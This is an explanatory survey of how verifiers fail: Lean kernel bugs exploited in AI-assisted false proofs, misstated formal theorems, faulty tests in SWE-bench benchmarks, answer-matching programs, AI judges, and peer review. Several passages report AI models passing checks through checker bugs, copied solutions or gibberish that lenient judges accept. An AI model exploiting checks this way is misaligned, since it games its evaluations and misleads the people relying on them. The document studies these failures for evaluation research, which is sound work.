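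The bug that drew public attention came three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance, that contained none of the placeholders Lean authors use for unfinished steps. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later.

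Lean users can define new kinds of data, and the kernel has to check each definition. For one complicated family of definitions, the kernel first translated the definition into a simpler form, and the translation dropped some parts before the kernel had checked them. A user could put a meaningless expression in one of those parts, derive a contradiction from it, and so prove any statement. The elaborator does check those parts, so an attack had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic.

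The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parts that the kernel missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that let the meaningless expression through. A fix for that bug already existed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

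The formula for independent checkers doesn't hold here, because a producer who knows a bug in each checker can build one proof that passes both, much as Albrecht and colleagues built composite numbers that passed every round of a primality test. Lean4lean's problem was more ordinary, since it inherited the bug when Carneiro carried over the official kernel's treatment of these definitions.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team look for more bugs, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The system found several other programming mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. According to Lean's release notes, even the recommended checking procedure would have missed some of them unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

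Lean has also had a flaw outside its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for a finished proof. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw in a low-level function that cuts up text, and stresses that the kernel's own rules were not at fault.

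People had asked for most of these discoveries. Breitner, a developer on the Lean team, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had told it to. But a model can come to rely on a bug without planning to cheat, because training rewards whatever passes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older case, in which a bug in Lean's front end let one command report success without the kernel having checked a finished theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on it.

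### Verified kernels

In October the Lean team began shipping kernels with a proof of soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that every object can be interpreted as a set in a way that makes every accepted statement true. No contradiction can have a model, so con-leche cannot accept one. The proof assumes that the set theory is itself consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some outside assumption necessary.

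Breitner had first tried a checker that would have justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Proving the checking program correct once adds no work when it runs, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 69% as many instructions as the official kernel.

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in theory have let a faulty one through. This is unlikely, because an ordinary proof would not trigger the known kernel bugs. A more plausible risk is a fault in the compiler or the supporting software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof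 would have to exploit similar faults in two unrelated compilers. Con-leche gives up some completeness in exchange for its guarantee. In the arena, it declined 6 of the 150 valid proofs, although it got none wrong.

### The dispute over independent checkers

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that independent checkers have never proved their worth. He knew of no case of one catching a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had now failed too. To make independent checking possible, Lean has to store every proof as a complete expression, which takes a lot of memory. Isabelle follows an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language itself prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so Isabelle doesn't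 need to keep the proofs.

Two days later, De Moura argued that independent checking had worked, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. The current version of nanoda no longer had its bug, so users who kept it up to date had some protection. The bug hunt strengthened this reply, since nanoda rejected proofs that exploited the newly found mistakes in the official kernel. This only partly weakens Paulson's claim about the record, because people found those mistakes by searching the kernel's code, rather than through nanoda rejecting a theorem that mathematicians had already accepted.

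Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel has no built-in rules for recursive functions or user-defined data. Isabelle instead constructs both from a few basic principles and proves that they behave as they should, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. De Moura's postmortem does not address this, and the Collatz bug was in the sort of rule that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel. Lean's developers have since moved some way towards Paulson's position. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and a tool that Breitner released in August constructs all of Lean's user-defined data types from five basic ones.

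The memory needed to store proofs is also a growing problem. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the largest projects. One proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel would certify only the formal statement it receives. Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about a Lean proof, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. He illustrates the first with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

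This mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel rejects every attempted proof. Misstatements that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the misstatement until the system found a trivial proof.

A statement can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. It then applies to nothing, and any conclusion can be proved from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports such a case in a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics had seemed faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions could not both hold. The project now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless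 placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The designers made their checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss a bad one.

Reading the statement is harder when its terms need long definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the objects in the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. That reasoning works for mistakes like the one in his version of Fermat's theorem, but less well for mistakes that weaken the theorem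 and leave it true.

Sometimes the formal code does not cover a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers who see Lean files beside a paper may wrongly assume that the kernel has checked its main result.

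The dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is about a different mismatch. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and released a Lean version with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a proof into Lean succeeds if its output compiles, but it can change the argument on the way, so a compiled file doesn't show that the original argument was right. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop.

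If the formal theorem is stated correctly, this criticism doesn't undermine it, because the Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever route it takes. The criticism does weaken the support for the written paper, which is what most mathematicians will read and build on. The general result about ambiguity describes a worst case, so it is little help in estimating how often translations fail in practice. The examples of mistranslation are better evidence that the problem is real.

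It is also unclear whether OpenAI's theorem answers the problem that mathematicians cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar Navier–Stokes prize only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the paper could not settle this question, because the gap is between the problem's official wording and its purpose.

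Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for misstatements on a larger scale, auditing five collections of Lean problems used to test AI models, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs searched for patterns that often cause errors. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without warning. When a program found a subtraction or division, it tried to prove that the problem's assumptions ruled out a negative difference or a zero divisor, and flagged the problem if it couldn't.

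The audit produced 4,833 findings, counting a problem once for each version it appears in. Most are warnings that a person would have to review. For 398 findings, the programs supplied a mechanical certificate that something was wrong. Half of these were in one version of ProverBench, where files used axioms or placeholders that could let a solver assume what it was supposed to prove. Another 79 were statements with a counterexample. Others were vacuous, like the Fresnel formula.

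Some of these faults lower test scores, and others raise them. The researchers corrected 20 problems whose original statements could not be proved. Two models had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another of the collections, some statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the models' scores.

Language models only partly help find such faults. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did worst on mistakes in the original problems, and next worst on errors in translating the mathematics into Lean, where finding the fault requires understanding what the problem's author meant.

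### Where each failure belongs

The failures sit in different components, and repairing one component does nothing for the others.

| Component | What goes wrong | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's program | It skips or botches a check, as in the Collatz "disproof" | False acceptance |
| The front end, compiler and supporting software | They report a success that the kernel's rules don't justify | False acceptance |
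| The equality procedure | It refuses expressions that the theory treats as equal | False rejection |
| The logic | Some true statements have no proof | False rejection |
| The author of the proof | Writing or rechecking the certificate costs too much | False rejection |
| The formal statement | It is weaker than intended, empty or false | False acceptance if weak or empty, false rejection if false |

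Verified kernels address the problem in the first row, and running them under two different compilers reduces the risk in the second. Better AI models have made certificates much easier to write. Someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to say must still check the formal statement, and the original problem may need checking too. One ProverBench problem gives the solution of an equation with two variables swapped, so even a faithful translation into Lean would be wrong.

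## Test suites and answer checkers: errors in both directions

Most programs have no formal statement of what they should do and no proof that they do it. Programmers check them by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the ones they expect. A test suite is a collection of such checks.

Suppose a function has to say whether a year is a leap year. Under the rule of the Gregorian calendar, a leap year is divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100 it must also be divisible by 400. A tester takes three cases from this rule: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 is, and 2000 is. This program passes all three:

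```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The program is wrong because it makes 2100 a leap year. Every correct program also passes, since the expected answers follow from the rule. Tests drawn correctly from a specification are therefore complete but unsound. Adding 2100 to the suite would catch this program, but no finite suite catches every wrong one, because a program can always look up the tested years in a table and answer "no" for all others.

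A test suite can catch most wrong programs and still leave many among those that pass. In the study of one-sided checks by Xu and colleagues, the published tests caught 87.9% of Qwen3-4B's wrong programs on the TACO problem collection and 91.3% on CodeContests. The false-acceptance rates were therefore similar, at about 12% and 9%, but 64.5% of the passing programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 20.7% on CodeContests. Most of that difference comes from the base rate. By the formula for the probability that an accepted program is right, the figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were right on TACO and about 25% on CodeContests.

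### Rice's theorem

No tool can remove all such errors. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved Rice's theorem, which states that for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no procedure that always halts can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. A property of behaviour depends only on what the program does for each input, including whether it crashes or runs forever, and is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

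The proof builds on Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Given any program P that needs no input, we can write a new function that first runs P, ignores its output, and then correctly answers whether the year is a leap year. If P stops, the new function is correct. If P runs forever, the function never answers, so it is wrong. A perfect checker of leap-year functions could therefore be used to decide whether any P stops, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other property that a never-answering program lacks. If a never-answering program has the property, the argument applies to the property's opposite.

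The theorem does not apply if the function only has to handle the years 1 to 9999 and must answer each within a second, because a tester can run all 9,999 cases and decide without error. A checker can also avoid errors by asking for a certificate, as a proof kernel does, or by declining to give a verdict on some programs. But a tool that halts with a verdict on every program must make mistakes, and its designer can only choose which kind.

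Suppose an input a is a whole number between −10 and 10. One program computes 100/(a × a + 1), which is always safe, and another computes 100/(a − 7), which divides by zero when a is 7. A simple static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, works out a range for each quantity. It treats the two factors in a × a as if they could differ, so it puts the product between −100 and 100 and the first divisor between −99 and 101. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns about a safe program. For the second divisor it finds a range of −17 to 3 and warns correctly. Its ranges always include every value a quantity can take, so it never misses a division by zero, but it sometimes warns about safe programs.

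Tests can miss errors. Both programs pass a suite that tries only 1, 2 and 3. A programmer who uses both methods can trust the analyser when it gives no warning and a test when it fails, but can't tell whether a program that draws a warning and passes every test has an error. More precise analysis and more tests leave fewer such programs undecided, but by Rice's theorem, no method that always halts can decide them all.

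### Tests that reject right programs

Real test suites lose the one guarantee that ideal tests have, because programmers often write them for a particular piece of code and not from a specification. For example, SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the change that solved it. A model receives the report and the old code, and the code it writes must pass two sets of hidden tests: some that failed before the developers' change and passed after it, and some that passed both before and after.

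The developers wrote those tests to check their own change, so the tests can depend on choices that nobody could guess from the report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that the tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. To remove tasks with such tests, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks in 2024, three to each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

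An OpenAI audit in February 2026 showed that many faults had survived. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one implementation, like the function name in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra, whose developers had fixed three reported problems in a single change. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the fix they had been asked for and still failed.

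The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

When a test rejects correct programs, passing it can be a sign that a model was trained on the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI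 stopped reporting the score after concluding that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks during training.

### Passing the tests and joining the project

The same benchmark also accepts code that the projects would reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written changes as they normally would. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 changes by five models for 95 tasks from three of the projects, and 265 of these changes had passed the tests.

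They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest rate a model could reach and divides the models' results by it, so a model with 34% of its changes merged scores 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points above their adjusted merge rates. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

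Whether all of these are false acceptances depends on what counts as correct. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, so they were wrong by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which makes them false acceptances only if a correct change must be one that a maintainer would merge. The maintainers' judgment is also imperfect, as their verdicts on the human changes show. The adjustment corrects for this only if they misjudge AI-written changes about as often as human ones. METR adds that the models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025.

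METR found little sign of the opposite error. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found wrongly rejected changes for only one task. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with it. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject right work, while METR counted rejected changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or it may work but be too untidy to merge. METR's sample is also small, so finding one task in 27 is compatible with a true share of nearly one in five.

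Tests written for human developers are also weak against deliberate attempts to pass them with wrong code. Studies surveyed by Gupta and Joshi found that changes known to be wrong can pass the tests for many SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### The successor benchmark

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. It found that many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, asks that people with an invitation be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one.

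The tests for another task have both kinds of error. The developers of flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses their earlier tests. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the answer "false", so it rejects a correct program and accepts one that repeats the developers' mistake.

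OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents that could run the code found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, with a researcher making the final decision. In a second review, software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The biggest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the estimate would miss any broken tasks among the other 445.

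The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must be passing about a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are easy because the tests check too little. Others come from copying. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

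OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). It named no replacement but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### Matching an answer with a key

Questions in mathematics and science often have a short final answer, which a program can compare with a key. The program finds the answer in the model's text, rewrites it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the key. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, because it would have to treat two different quantities as equal. However, it can reject a right answer, because there are far too many ways of writing one for the program to recognise them all.

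*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of right answers that such a program rejected. For a geometry question, the answer key had π/4 and the model answered 45°. For a counting question, the answer key had the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

They tested three widely used programs on answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, followed by recall, the share of right answers that the program accepts (1 minus the false-rejection rate). MATH contains competition problems, Skywork-OR1 contains harder mathematics, and WebInstruct-Verified covers other subjects such as physics and finance.

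| Program | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.47 |

In mathematics the programs rejected between 5% and 22% of right answers, and in general science between 42% and 65%. They rejected right answers from stronger models more often, because those models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. GPT-4o labeled which answers were right, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on 1,000 examples.

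High precision alone does not show that a checker rarely accepts wrong answers. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a checker with 95% recall and 99% precision still accepts about 9% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi survey a study that gives more direct evidence. In it, a checker accepted none of the wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

The largest count of false rejections comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a small reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times and collected 226,000 answers that a program called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two AI models then rechecked these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and disagreed with the models' verdict on one. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary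 language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and in notation.

This 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-rejection rate instead divides the same 87,000 by the number of right answers, which is much larger. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If the program had accepted all the answers outside the 226,000, and all of those were right, the false-rejection rate would be about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some of the million were wrong or lacked an answer in the required format.

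*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much worse result across many subjects. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged right, a program based on the Hugging Face checker agreed on only 22.2%. A model trained to compare answers agreed with Gemini on 78.7%. The program did worst when the answer was a list or a phrase, and the trained model helped most in fields such as physics and engineering. If Gemini accepted some wrong answers, the program was right to reject them, and the 22.2% figure makes it look less accurate than it is.

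### One tool, two settings

A checker's error rates also depend on how it is set up. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the answer key lists ten whole numbers, from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14. A model gave the same numbers split into two sets. The Hugging Face library rejected the answer, but a version of the same checker in the training software verl accepted it.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured such differences without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin took 4,990 answer keys and rewrote each in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop, a line break or extra spaces, so any rejection of a rewritten key is a mistake. Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the Hugging Face library with different settings. The one that expected answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, accepted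 79.9%, and the one that expected plain expressions accepted 53.8%. Their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the pairs of key and rewrite. Two papers could therefore use the same library and report quite different scores for the same model.

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures, and a programmer could fix most of those easily. Hard mathematics was rarely the cause. Another set-up, which compares answers first as text, then as numbers and finally with algebra software, never wrongly rejected a rewrite but crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of them. Xin's figures compare the checkers with one another but do not give their false-rejection rates in practice, because models produce some of these rewrites more often than others.

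Xin also altered right answers to make them wrong, and found one of the rare ways in which such a program accepts wrong answers. The set-up that compares numbers tolerates a difference of 0.01% to allow for rounding, so it rejects 5,001 when the key is 5,000, a difference of 0.02%, but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Overall it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, but that figure depends entirely on how many of the keys are 10,000 or more. The other three set-ups accepted none.

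### AI judges

A language model can recognise that π/4 and 45° are the same angle, so people use AI judges where matching programs fail. Huang and colleagues gave several judges only the answers that the Hugging Face program had rejected. A judge trained for this task accepted 80% to 93% of the correct answers among these, depending on the collection, and 86% to 94% of the answers it accepted were correct.

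When a judge can overrule the program's rejections, an answer passes if either checker accepts it. This usually reduces wrongful rejections but lets more wrong answers through. When Huang and colleagues added a small, untrained judge in this way, recall on Skywork-OR1 rose from 0.877 to 0.903 and precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954.

AI judges are more biased towards accepting answers when they have no answer key. In the study of one-sided checks, the two small models that searched their own mathematical answers for errors found them in only 12.5% and 8.8% of the wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of about 90%. Much of this bias comes from the procedure, which accepts an answer unless the judge finds an error, and a weak judge seldom finds one.

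Some judges accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning before deciding often accepted blank characters or gibberish, while judges that give only a verdict mostly rejected them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. A model in training can learn to exploit this error by producing such text.

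Not every model used as a checker leans this way. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured the error rates of three reward models, which are models that score a piece of work. AceMath-7B-RM, the strict checker from the discussion of error rates, accepted very few wrong solutions to school mathematics problems but rejected many right ones. On the same problems, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 accepted 21.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of the right ones. RM-Mistral-7B, which judged computer programs, accepted 53% of the wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of the right ones.

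El Mansouri and colleagues applied a threshold to each score to get a verdict, so AceMath's strictness may come partly from the choice of threshold. The earlier caution about AceMath's artificial mistakes applies to all three models, because the researchers created the incorrect examples by changing numbers in correct solutions and adding bugs to correct programs.

### What decides the direction of error

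Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. The dependence on what it tests follows from the definitions. A checker accepts wrong outputs if the condition it tests is weaker than the standard of rightness, as with the three leap-year tests, and rejects right ones if the condition is stronger, as with a program that accepts only answers written much like the key. Many real checks are too weak in one respect and too strong in another, so they make both errors.

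A faulty answer key also causes both errors, because the checker accepts the key's wrong answer and rejects the right one. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, were wrong.

Who writes a check matters because people tend to write tests with one solution in mind. A developer who has just fixed a bug writes a test to confirm that fix, and has no reason to consider whether someone else would choose the same names. Someone who writes tests to block known-wrong code can end up rejecting correct code too. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests to repair weak suites for software tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

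This also complicates the measurement of false acceptances, because researchers often count them by running a larger test suite on programs that passed a smaller one. One study in the survey did this for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and inspected the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half were wrong, and the extended suite had rejected the rest by mistake. Counting all of them as false acceptances would have roughly doubled the correct count.

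## Peer review and expert panels: human checkers measured

Little research comes with a formal proof or a test suite. To decide whether to publish a paper, a journal usually asks two or three researchers in the same field, called referees or reviewers, to read it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Errors in these verdicts are hard to count because a journal may reject a paper that everyone involved thinks is correct.

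### What an acceptance certifies

Suppose a selective journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 600 are correct, and has room for 60. Even if its referees never misjudge correctness, it has to reject at least 540 correct papers. Its false-rejection rate is therefore at least 90% if a paper only has to be correct to count as right, but could be zero if the paper must also be among the 60 most interesting.

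Some journals, such as PLOS ONE, avoid this ambiguity by asking referees to judge whether a study is technically sound and to ignore its importance. At most journals, a rejection is weak evidence that a paper is wrong, but an acceptance does imply that the referees found no serious mistake that the authors left uncorrected. Correctness is the standard below, except where a study measured something else.

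A referee's acceptance is weaker evidence of correctness than readers often assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines give authors the primary responsibility for correctness. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a long social process, in which they read, criticise and generalise it and absorb it into their own work. They first made this argument with Alan Perlis in 1979. If they are right, a referee's acceptance is provisional and later readers do much of the checking.

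### Planted errors

An experimenter who adds errors to a manuscript can count how many the reviewers find. Godlee, Gale and Martyn did this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998). They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names made no clear difference to that average, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports. But hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection, so the recommendations seem to have depended on more than the weaknesses reviewers noticed.

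In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a training session, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

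Finding 2.58 of nine major errors is a detection rate of about 29%. If all errors were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, all three reviewers would miss 0.71³, or about 36%, of the errors. The true figure is probably higher, because some errors are harder to find and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

The share of errors that reviewers miss differs from their false-acceptance rate, because one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) measured both. They sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with ten major and 13 minor errors. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 15 recommended acceptance, 67 revision and 117 rejection. Those who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, and those who recommended rejection 39%. A paper with only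 one major error is more likely to be accepted, because reviewers have fewer chances to find a reason to reject it.

Editors can also accept a paper against their referees' advice. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 of the submissions drew comments that recognised any of the paper's scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Bohannon included publishers with poor reputations and tested no subscription journals, so the 62% acceptance rate among journals that reached a decision does not describe journals in general.

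### AI reviewers

AI models can now check a paper for errors in minutes, although early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched one of them. Some of the other reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded.

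In *To Err Is Human* (late 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker built on GPT-5 over published papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts reviewed 316 of the errors it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. 程 (2026) writes in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that such a checker reported an average of 4.7 objective errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas. About 31% of papers from the NeurIPS conference had at least one error that might affect how a reader interprets the results.

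How badly peer review did here depends on what counts as a wrong paper. If any objective error makes a paper wrong, almost every paper the referees accepted was wrong. If only errors that could affect a paper's interpretation count, referees wrongly accepted roughly three in ten of the NeurIPS papers, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the checker's own mistakes. The average number of errors in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but this doesn't prove that refereeing got worse, because longer papers would also contain more errors.

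More recent models have found mistakes in difficult proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used an AI verifier called OSVERIFY to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. OSVERIFY found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and experts might have had to work hard to find them unaided. The theorems may still be true, since a flawed proof can be easy to repair.

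An AI reviewer can also reject a lot of correct work. In November 2026 Casey Handmer published an audit, made with Claude Opus 5.5, that listed 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own errors, which experts quickly recognised. The audit screened about 50,000 papers, but only for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot-written text. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

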